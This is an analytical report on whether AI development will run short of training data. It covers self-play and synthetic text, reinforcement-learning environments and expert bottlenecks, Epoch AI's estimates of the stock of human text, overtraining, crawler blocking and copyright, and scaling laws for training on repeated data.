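The analogy is weakest for ordinary text, which has no equivalent of winning. *The Data Wall is Important* makes this point by considering self-play for a text predictor. The predictor succeeds when it correctly guesses what a person wrote next. If it also generates the text, nothing outside the model can show that a guess was wrong. A model that greatly overestimated how often people say "fiddle dee dee" would put the phrase into much of its synthetic text, and later models trained on that text would learn to overuse it too. In an interview with O'Brien,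 Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, compared the process to photocopying a photocopy.

Patel had raised the problem of evaluation earlier in *Will scaling work?*, an essay that stages a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic. The sceptic estimates that the data falls five orders of magnitude short of what scaling to human-level AI would take, far too much for repetition or slightly better algorithms to make up. The sceptic grants that self-play worked for AlphaGo, but only because the program could judge itself by a concrete result, which few kinds of intellectual work have.

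Games are also fast to practice. A computer can play one out in a fraction of a second, and the rules contain everything that determines the outcome. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on self-driving cars, whose developers also relied on repeated practice. Their work has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly they can learn from each round of driving. Compute can replace experience only to the extent that a computer can simulate what would have happened.

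The second view is thus well supported in fields where programs can check answers quickly, and much less so elsewhere. For it to hold in other fields, either skills learned in the checkable fields must carry over, or there must be a reliable way to check answers in those other fields.

### Tasks as the scarce input

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to earn rewards on tasks, so a developer who relies on it needs tasks and graders more than text. In 2023, Amodei treated it mainly as a fallback in case next-word prediction stopped working. Amodei told Patel that it would slow developers down a bit because somebody has to design what the model is rewarded for, whereas text prediction comes with a ready-made objective. The third view starts from this extra design work. By 2025 the method had become central. Sholto Douglas, who was working on it at Anthropic, told Patel (2025) that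 reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked" and could reach the reliability of a human expert, given the right feedback.

Amodei gave the optimistic version of the view in *Dario Amodei*, a second interview with Patel, in February 2026. On tasks such as mathematics contests, each doubling of training time raises scores by a similar amount. Amodei said that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks, and he regarded it as the same scaling seen in pretraining.

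According to Amodei, developers don't need a training task for every skill, just as they didn't need a document for every possible sentence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by working out how they were related. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, generalising more as the range of tasks widens from mathematics contests to code and then to many others. Amodei put the chance of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. The one fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though Amodei said that skills were already carrying over to such work from tasks that can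 be verified.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same activity. Laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people do not need to rehearse every program they might one day use. If models will not soon learn this way, Patel argued, then AGI is not close.

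Patel supports this with a remark by the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Now laboratories spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example answers, then train models on them. Millidge saw the need for so much expert effort as a sign that the models still lack the core of human learning, and slightly lengthened his timelines.

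Patel also describes a dinner where a biologist talked about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job consists of many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training process for each task would take more work than it saved, and people are valuable because they don't need one. For this reason, Patel expected AGI in "the next decade or two", much later than those who thought it a few years away.

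Patel anticipates two replies. The first is that clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century, and asks why laboratories would teach models to make slides if they expected this to happen soon. The second reply is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge.

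The dilemma is open to two objections. A laboratory that expected a breakthrough in three years would still want a product to sell in the meantime, so its spending on Excel environments is weak evidence of what it expects in the longer run. Amodei also rejects the first step, since a laboratory can build environments to develop general ability. Neither objection refutes Patel's point about cost. If each new field needs its own expert-built tasks, progress depends on the supply of experts and their time, which more compute does not quickly increase.

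Patel developed this in a 2026 piece excerpted in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data, which requires the model to have some chance of success, or there will be no good attempts to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can improve itself with compute alone, but one that never succeeds needs human examples to get started. Patel therefore expects developers to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field they want a model to master.

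People who build environments also report a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. For tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, the company needs skilled attackers, and there are "only so many" of the best ones to hire. McIntyre said that trying to go too fast produces "slop". Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks that delays of this kind could make a period of very rapid AI progress last several years longer. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use such data would take longer still.

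Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought takes the other side in the same article. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible, and Davidson expects AI systems to find such methods soon after they take over AI research. Developers' spending on outside data has also risen to billions of dollars a year within about two years. But the teenager's example doesn't indicate how long it will take to find such methods, and neither side has much evidence on that.

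Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* falls between the other two views. Forethought argues that today's methods draw on human quality, whether developers filter the web, pay experts or have models rebuild software that people wrote. Above human level there is no such source, so AI systems will have to make data better than any that exists. They could do this through reinforcement learning, or by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result. The extra work would make every step take longer by about the same proportion, which Forethought suggests might be 50%. Steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would then take 18, 9 and 4.5. Progress would still accelerate, but each level would take 50% longer to reach. This assumes that the proportion stays constant. If good data became harder to make at each level, later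 steps could get longer instead of shorter.

### Where the views part

The three views differ more over quantities than principles. Altman agreed in 2023 that internet text would run out, and Sutskever named synthetic data a year and a half later as one possible way forward. Much of the remaining disagreement is about four factual questions.

Epoch AI has estimated that by 2030 developers will have data equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images, audio, video and some repetition. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, enough to delay a shortage by almost five years if compute keeps growing 5-fold a year. A shortage could affect forecasts for the early 2030s if the stock is near the bottom of the range, but can be left out of most forecasts if it is near the top.

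Sutskever compared data to fuel, which implies that training uses it up, but developers can train on the same text more than once. Zuckerberg told Patel that Llama 3 was still learning after 15 trillion tokens, and that more training on the most valuable text would have improved it further. Using every page five times would postpone the limit by two years, if each repeat were as useful as new text and the estimate of the stock did not already include reuse.

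Companies routinely train small models on the output of large ones, as Transformer notes, but this shows only that a weaker model can learn from a stronger one. Altman's event horizon requires that text written by a model improve a model that is already as good as the one that wrote it, and that the gains continue as developers generate more text.

Amodei's and Patel's forecasts differ on how far reinforcement learning improves performance beyond the tasks used in training. Amodei's requires practice on checkable tasks to improve work that no program can grade, while Patel's assumes that most skills will need their own examples. If skills transfer well, a broad but limited set of environments would be enough, and compute would again determine the pace of progress. Otherwise, the number of environments would have to grow with the number of jobs, and the forecast would depend on how quickly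 experts can build them.

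## How much human text exists and when it would run out

The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens and the forecast that developers will exhaust them around 2028 come from one study by Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues published it in 2022 and largely rewrote it in 2024, with new methods and a far higher estimate of usable text. Both versions estimate the year in which the largest training sets will match the stock of text in size.

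### Measuring the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the 2024 version estimates how many pages Google has indexed. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, measured the share of pages containing each one in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample, for example, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, the public web archive that many training sets start from, has only about 75 billion unique addresses.

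At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the median comes to about 510 trillion tokens of raw text. Two choices in the method could have skewed this figure. The study used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page does for the same words. If the search page's count is the right one, the stock is half as large, and by the doubling rule the shortage would come ten months sooner. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts the share for the whole web nearer 20%. If the lower share is right, the true total would be 2.25 times as high, and the shortage would come a year later.

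The web also grows, but its growth is hard to detect. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade with no clear trend, while the number of internet users has risen by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size, or the measurements may miss growth outside Western countries. To project the stock forward, Villalobos and colleagues therefore assume that people write text in proportion to the number of people online. This kind of model fitted data on Reddit posts better than a plain exponential or an S-curve. It gives growth of a few percent a year, whereas training sets had been more than doubling each year.

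### From raw text to usable text

Much of the text on the web is duplicated or too poor to train on, so the study reduces the raw total to account for quality. It then increases the result because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues say this second adjustment multiplies the total by 2 to 5. The study goes from 510 trillion raw tokens to 300 trillion usable ones, so the quality adjustment must keep between about an eighth and three tenths of the raw text.

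The 300 trillion figure therefore corresponds to between 60 and 150 trillion distinct tokens, each used two to five times. Comparisons with a real training run have to count every pass the model makes over its data. A developer who trained on each page only once would run out of text much sooner.

The 90% interval, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, is wide mainly because each step of the estimate multiplies the uncertainty of the one before. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the summary gives 300 trillion tokens as enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would need about 400 trillion. The difference equals about four months of growth in compute at the current rate.

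### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues project the size of future training sets by averaging two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.5-fold a year. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and uses the square-root rule to calculate how much text a compute-optimal run of that size would need. The combined projection reaches the estimated stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence.

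The table below shows a simplified version of the calculation behind these dates. The middle column starts from the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), and the right-hand column starts from the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 (July 2025).

| Usable stock (tokens) | Date if training sets grow 2.5× a year | Date if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | mid-2026 | August 2026 |
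| 300 trillion | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | late 2028 | mid-2029 |

At these rates, even the largest plausible stock would last until 2029. The later dates in the published range therefore depend on demand growing more slowly. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as total chip production does, 1,000 trillion tokens would last until mid-2032.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could keep improving models for three to six years after the date when the curves meet, at a falling rate, by making them larger without adding text. They also expect developers to adopt other sources of data before the text runs out, so the date is not a forecast of when progress will stop.

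Better training methods could also delay the date. The study cites an estimate that they reduce the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8), and suggests this might be fast enough to make up for the missing text. However, when compute grows 5-fold a year, the demand for text grows about 2.2-fold. A 2.5-fold gain would offset that growth only if nearly all the gain came from needing less text, and nobody knows how much of it does. Choosing documents more carefully helps less. In one experiment the study cites, it was worth about as much as 20% more text, which would delay the shortage by less than three months.

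### Why the 2022 version expected an earlier shortage

The original study divided text into low and high quality and estimated separately when each would run out. It used five methods to estimate the amount of low-quality text, with central estimates ranging from 96 trillion words, based on Common Crawl, to 146 quadrillion, based on all digitally recorded speech. Combining them gave a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion words. Villalobos and colleagues interpreted this range in terms of the effort needed to collect the text. A single rich company could probably get about 100 trillion words, all the large technology companies together could get ten times as many, and reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide project to record people's messages, calls and video meetings.

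High-quality text meant text that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing or many readers' upvotes. The study counted three kinds directly:

- digitised books, with 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
- scientific papers, with 0.6 to 1 trillion
- public computer code, with the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion

Such material made up 30% to 50% of a good training set at the time, so the study scaled the total up to 9 trillion words, with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion.

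The scaling step produced the early date. It counted good web text only in fixed proportion to books, papers and code, so the supply of books and papers limited the estimate, however much good text the web contained. Both projections of demand reached the high-quality stock in 2024, with 90% intervals that ended before 2026. For low-quality text, the central dates were 2032 and 2040.

Two findings raised the estimate. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections, which increased the high-quality stock about fivefold. Later work on repeated text increased it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes raise the starting estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

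Before the revised study appeared, Llama 3 had already shown that the old estimate was too low. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate for all high-quality text. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the top of the estimate's interval. The forecast was partly right, since developers did pass 9 trillion words in 2024, but they went on to use web text that the study had not counted as high quality.

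In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called the assumptions behind their exhaustion dates unrealistic. They gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, a figure they got by polling some of Epoch AI's staff and averaging the answers. News coverage that gave only the dates left out these doubts.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

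The June 2024 figure appears to be Epoch AI's latest published estimate for text alone, so the best test of it is how much data developers have used since. Epoch AI's table of training sets up to August 2025 lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 models and 36 trillion for Qwen3. More recent models have not used more. ForkLog reports more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek-V4, and Lockwood gives 30 trillion for the main pretraining stage of MAI-Base-1, the model underlying Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

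| Model | Release | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 70 billion | 214 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | over 32 trillion | 49 billion | 650 | 11% |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | 35 billion | 860 | 10% |
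| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | over 20 trillion | 3 billion | 6,700 | 7% |

The largest training sets grew as projected until the spring of 2025. At 2.5-fold a year, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have become 37.5 trillion a year later, almost exactly the size of Qwen3's training set. Another year at that rate would have brought the largest sets to 94 trillion tokens by the time DeepSeek-V4 appeared, nearly three times what DeepSeek used. Epoch AI now puts the historical rate at 3.7-fold a year, which makes the gap wider.

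One entry in Epoch AI's table does fit the trend. It lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch seems to have inferred this number from compute. The table lists 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the model, and dividing that by 6 FLOP per token for each of its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens. If OpenAI spent part of that compute on reinforcement learning, it used less text in pretraining. It may also have trained the model on some of the text several times.

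Limited compute is a simpler explanation for the levelling-off than a shortage of good text, because these developers seem to have had enough text for the models they could train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, for which compute-optimal training would need under 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used more than five times as many. The optimum is probably higher for mixture-of-experts models, which would make the true excess smaller, but a developer struggling to find text would still be unlikely to train a relatively small model on so much of it.

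Much less is known about the largest runs, because the companies that train them rarely publish token counts. Published counts can also overstate the amount of human text, because some include synthetic text. Arcee AI, an American developer, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens from a dataset for which more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text had been generated. Tramel keeps a record of the synthetic share for each model, which lists none for Llama 3.1 and is still blank for many other models. When the share is unknown, a rise in tokens from one model to the next may come entirely from synthetic text.

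Microsoft's report also provides a rough check on the size of the web. It describes a crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. That is almost five times Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's index and equals the top of the estimate's interval. At 2,000 tokens a page, the crawl would contain 2.4 quadrillion raw tokens. A crawl can include many near-copies and pages that Google would leave out, so the figure doesn't show that the stock of good text is five times as large. But it makes the lower end of Epoch AI's page count look less likely.

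### The effect of overtraining

The dates above assume about 20 tokens per parameter. For any other ratio r, a run of C FLOP needs

D = √(r × C / 6)

tokens. At 100 times the usual ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP trains a model of 91 billion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens, instead of the compute-optimal 18 trillion. Turning the formula round gives the compute at which a developer reaches the limit of 300 trillion tokens.

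| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at 10^26 FLOP | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens | Date on the 5-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | early 2028 |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | early 2027 |
| 400 | 82 trillion | 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP | early 2026 |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | early 2025 |

These results agree with the published ones from Villalobos and colleagues, who expected developers to use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained models by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

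They consider such an extreme ratio for commercial reasons. In their economic model, a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between training and answering users, and chooses the most profitable model size. A smaller model leaves more compute for paying customers. Demand rises as the model improves and falls as the price goes up.

The best ratio of training data to parameters depends on how strongly customers react to quality and price. If they care little about price, the developer should stay close to the compute-optimal ratio. If they are moderately sensitive to price, overtraining at five times that ratio is worthwhile. If they respond strongly to both quality and price, the best ratio for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is 100 times the compute-optimal one, and it keeps rising with compute. The study assumed these sensitivities rather than measuring them. It also left out the cost of obtaining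 text, which would rise as text became scarce and make overtraining less attractive.

Developers have reached very high ratios of training tokens to parameters, but only on small models. NVIDIA (2026) trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has just 3 billion active parameters, on more than 20 trillion tokens, over 300 times the usual ratio. By the standard formula, training took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model used less compute than Chinchilla but more than fourteen times as much text. That is still far less than the available supply of human text.

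A company whose customers want a model with broad knowledge also can't shrink it indefinitely. In the tests reported in *DeepSeek-V4 (2026)*, the smaller version of the model did much worse than the larger one on general-knowledge questions, which DeepSeek attributes to the number of parameters. The 2025 date assumes a strategy that no developer is known to have followed at the largest scale. For heavily used frontier models, a ratio of a few hundred is more plausible, and it would bring the limit forward by about two years.

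### Text, images and video outside the estimate

The stock covers only public text that people wrote. The largest source it leaves out is private communication. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 760 trillion tokens of text. They estimated each platform's text and divided it by the platform's share of web traffic. The results ranged from 140 trillion to 3 quadrillion tokens depending on the platform, so they consider the figure accurate only to an order of magnitude.

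Messaging apps hold a similar amount. In 2020, Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day, and messages in a WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words. The study converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. It seems to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, or 260 trillion a year. Email could add hundreds of trillions more each year, even if only a tenth of messages are unique.

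Including closed platforms and messaging could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens. The study estimates that the extra text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to gain even that much, because the people who wrote this text did not expect a company to train on it, its quality is probably poor, and it is divided among several competing firms.

**Books and articles behind paywalls** are more useful but add little to the supply. The 2022 estimates put digitised books and scientific papers at 1.5 to 3.5 trillion tokens combined, about 1% of the usable stock. Amazon listed about 48.5 million printed books, and scanning them all would yield around 6 trillion tokens. Such text could be very useful in a specialised field despite its small volume, but it would delay a general shortage by only a few weeks.

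**Video and audio** look far larger, but most of the apparent supply is images and only a small part is speech. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year. The study counts each second as 30 tokens and estimates that all online video contains around a quadrillion. Its stated inputs give 300 trillion tokens for ten years of YouTube, but the paper gives 100 trillion, so the total may be several times too low. The 2022 version estimated that YouTube gains between 130 billion and 1.3 trillion spoken words a year. At that rate, ten years of transcripts would contain 2 to 16 trillion tokens, at most about 5% of the usable stock.

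Photographs add a few hundred trillion tokens, also at 30 tokens each. That number is a compromise, since one estimate is that an image carries about as much information as three words, while image models typically use hundreds of tokens per image. The useful amount could easily be ten times higher or lower. It's also unclear how much models learn about language or reasoning from pictures. If they learn a lot, supply would hardly be a problem, because cameras can produce new video far faster than people can write. The image sensors made in 2020 alone could record 2 × 10^17 seconds of video a year.

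People also write new text whenever they use an AI product. The study cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But most of the text in a conversation is the model's output. If users typed one word for every ten they received, they would have added less than 5 trillion tokens a year at that time. Their messages may be more useful as feedback than as extra text, since they often show whether an answer worked.

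### Blocked crawlers, copyright and AI-written pages

Some of the public stock may become unavailable. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and many began doing so after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) measured this change by auditing 14,000 web domains used in training sets. It was produced by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. Within a year, robots.txt files had restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

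If developers lost the same shares of the whole stock, the limit would come modestly sooner, by about three weeks for a loss of 5%, five months for 28% and nine months for 45%. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Losing a fifth of the stock would bring the limit forward by a little over three months. These estimates give every page equal weight, but the sites that block crawlers include many news organisations and forums whose text is better than average.

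Blocking also doesn't affect copies that developers already have, so it mainly cuts off new text and hurts newcomers more than companies with years of stored crawls. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. The size of Microsoft's crawl suggests that a large company could still collect enormous amounts of public text in 2026.

Copyright law could remove more text from the supply, because it also applies to stored copies. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on whether they could train on copyrighted books. One held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to their market, and warned that training without permission would often be unlawful. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over about 500,000 pirated books,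 or roughly $3,000 each. For a book of 100,000 words that is about 2.4 cents a token, and at that price a trillion tokens would cost $24 billion. Damages for piracy are a poor guide to what a licence would cost, but no developer could pay close to that price for text on the scale of the web.

Actual licences have been much cheaper. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. If courts required licences for all text, rich developers could still buy the best sources, but small websites would be hard to license at any price because there are so many owners to find.

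AI-written pages also reduce the supply, because they make up a growing share of what appears online. The marketing firm Graphite reported in 2025 that about half of the new articles it sampled from Common Crawl were AI-generated, according to an automatic detector that makes some mistakes. Because of such pages, the web's growth no longer measures how much people write. The effect on the date when human text runs out is small, because most of the stock is older. If human text grew by 3.5% a year instead of the 7% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed in 2022, the stock after five years would be 15% smaller, and the shortage would arrive two to three months sooner.

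## How much can be gained by reusing the same text

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already assumes that developers will train on each page two to five times. This assumption is based on experiments with fairly small models. Newer work suggests that careless repetition does more harm than those experiments implied, but that careful training can get more out of the same text.

### Why repeats teach less

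When a model first trains on a page, many of its errors come from gaps in its general knowledge of language and the world, so correcting them also helps with other pages. On later passes it already predicts the page fairly well, so the corrections get smaller and more of them concern details that appear only on that page. After enough passes the model overfits, and its loss on new text starts to rise.

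Researchers measure the value of repeated text by the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. If ten passes over 1 billion tokens do as well as one pass over 6 billion, the multiplier is 6. But loss can understate the value of repetition. Gao, Luo and colleagues (*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, 2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the same 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. Its loss on unseen text began to rise after about 28 passes, but its benchmark scores did not start to fall until about 84.

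### Four passes at little cost

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff, is the usual starting point. The team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. The largest comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters. One trained once on 178 billion different tokens, and the other trained four times on 44 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. Under the constants in the worked example, training on 17% less text would raise the loss by the same amount, so four passes over the 44 billion tokens had about the same effect as one pass over 3.4 times as many different tokens.

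The team summarised its results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

D′ = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* a fitted constant of about 15. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text and 16 passes about 10 times, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times.

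The study also found that developers could fill up to half the training set with computer code without hurting performance on ordinary language tasks. Adding an equal amount of code to the text and then training on the mix four times would give eight times as many useful tokens. This works for a small corpus but not for frontier models, because there are only a few trillion tokens of public code.

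A more serious limitation is that effective data can only rise with more passes in the formula, so it cannot describe a model that gets worse. When fitting the formula, the team left out most of the runs in which this happened.

### When repetition does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the scaling law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their law counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

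P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P a fitted constant. Overfitting therefore gets worse with more repeats, a larger model or less distinct text. On runs with repeated text, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss, against 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four fitted constants explained over 99%, and in that version each further repeat does more damage than the last.

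The size of the penalty depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The table shows what the fitted laws imply for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens, using the four-constant version of the penalty.

| Passes | 2023 formula | Penalty law, ordinary weight decay | Penalty law, strong weight decay |
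|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7× | 3.6× | 3.9× |
| 8 | 6.6× | 4.9× | 6.6× |
| 16 | 10.5× | 2.7× | 7.4× |

The laws give very similar results at four passes. By 16 passes, the gain for the model with ordinary weight decay is less than half of what it was at eight. The last column slightly overstates the benefit of strong weight decay, because strong weight decay raises the loss when a model sees each token only once.

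The new law also reverses the 2023 study's advice on allocating compute when text is scarce, which was to train smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to the study's use of Chinchilla constants fitted to other experiments. When they refitted the constants to the study's own single-pass runs, its formula also gave larger models and fewer passes. They tested both recommendations with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes had a loss 0.09 lower than one with 950 million parameters trained for seven.

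Other experiments confirm that larger models tolerate fewer repeats when the amount of text stays the same. Roberts and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of natural text got worse after three passes, while adding rewritten versions of the text gave better results. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web pages. When the specialised text was mathematical and scientific, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with eight. For a model with 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 passes did, and took half the training.

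Frontier developers, though, would enlarge the model and the dataset together. Wang and Kanamori cite another 2026 study that kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. The simplest penalty law is less encouraging because it depends only on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. If both grow in proportion, the penalty stays constant while the benefit of extra text keeps shrinking.

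In the worked example, going from one pass over 75 trillion tokens to four would lower the loss by 0.0074 if repeated text were as good as fresh text. With ordinary weight decay, the penalty for repetition would be 0.0138, so the repeats would do more harm than good. Strong weight decay would reduce the penalty to 0.0042, making the four passes worth as much as one pass over about 1.7 times as much distinct text. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to the 2023 runs, they got a much smaller constant, which implies a penalty of 0.0017 and a multiplier of 2.7. The first two penalties are extrapolated more than 10,000-fold in model size from their own runs, and the third more than 1,000-fold from the 2023 runs, so all three are weak evidence about any actual frontier run. But they are a reason to doubt that four passes will fall as little short of fresh text there as they did at 8.7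 billion parameters.

### Spending compute to learn more from each page

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their baseline was the best result they could get by tuning model size, learning rate and number of passes over the text. With ordinary weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

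Stronger regularisation removed this problem. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.1 times as much text. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raised the multiplier only to 2.3.

Ensembling several models with different random starting points gave a larger gain. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models together matched what the baseline achieved with 3.75 times as much text, and this multiplier was estimated to approach 5.2 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. The multipliers changed little between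 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, which suggests that they might persist with more text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but developers can pass most of its advantage to a smaller model by training that model on text the ensemble has generated, a form of distillation. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of real text and the output of eight such models kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A model trained on the output of a teacher its own size also outperformed that teacher.

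The same paper reports a multiplier of 17.5 for further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of models with 3 billion parameters, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, beat one such model trained on the full 73 billion. However, the 73-billion-token run used the original training settings, while the 4-billion-token runs used improved ones. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the multiplier comes from better settings.

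These gains also take a lot of compute. If each model in the five-model ensemble made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute for a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens. If compute keeps growing at its current rate, developers would need almost six years after reaching the cap to have enough for the same ratio at the frontier. They could adopt stronger weight decay much sooner, since it requires no extra compute per step.

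### Do diffusion models learn more from repeats?

Ordinary language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a page repeats the same prediction tasks. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens and learns to fill them in from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change on each pass, so the same page provides many different prediction tasks.

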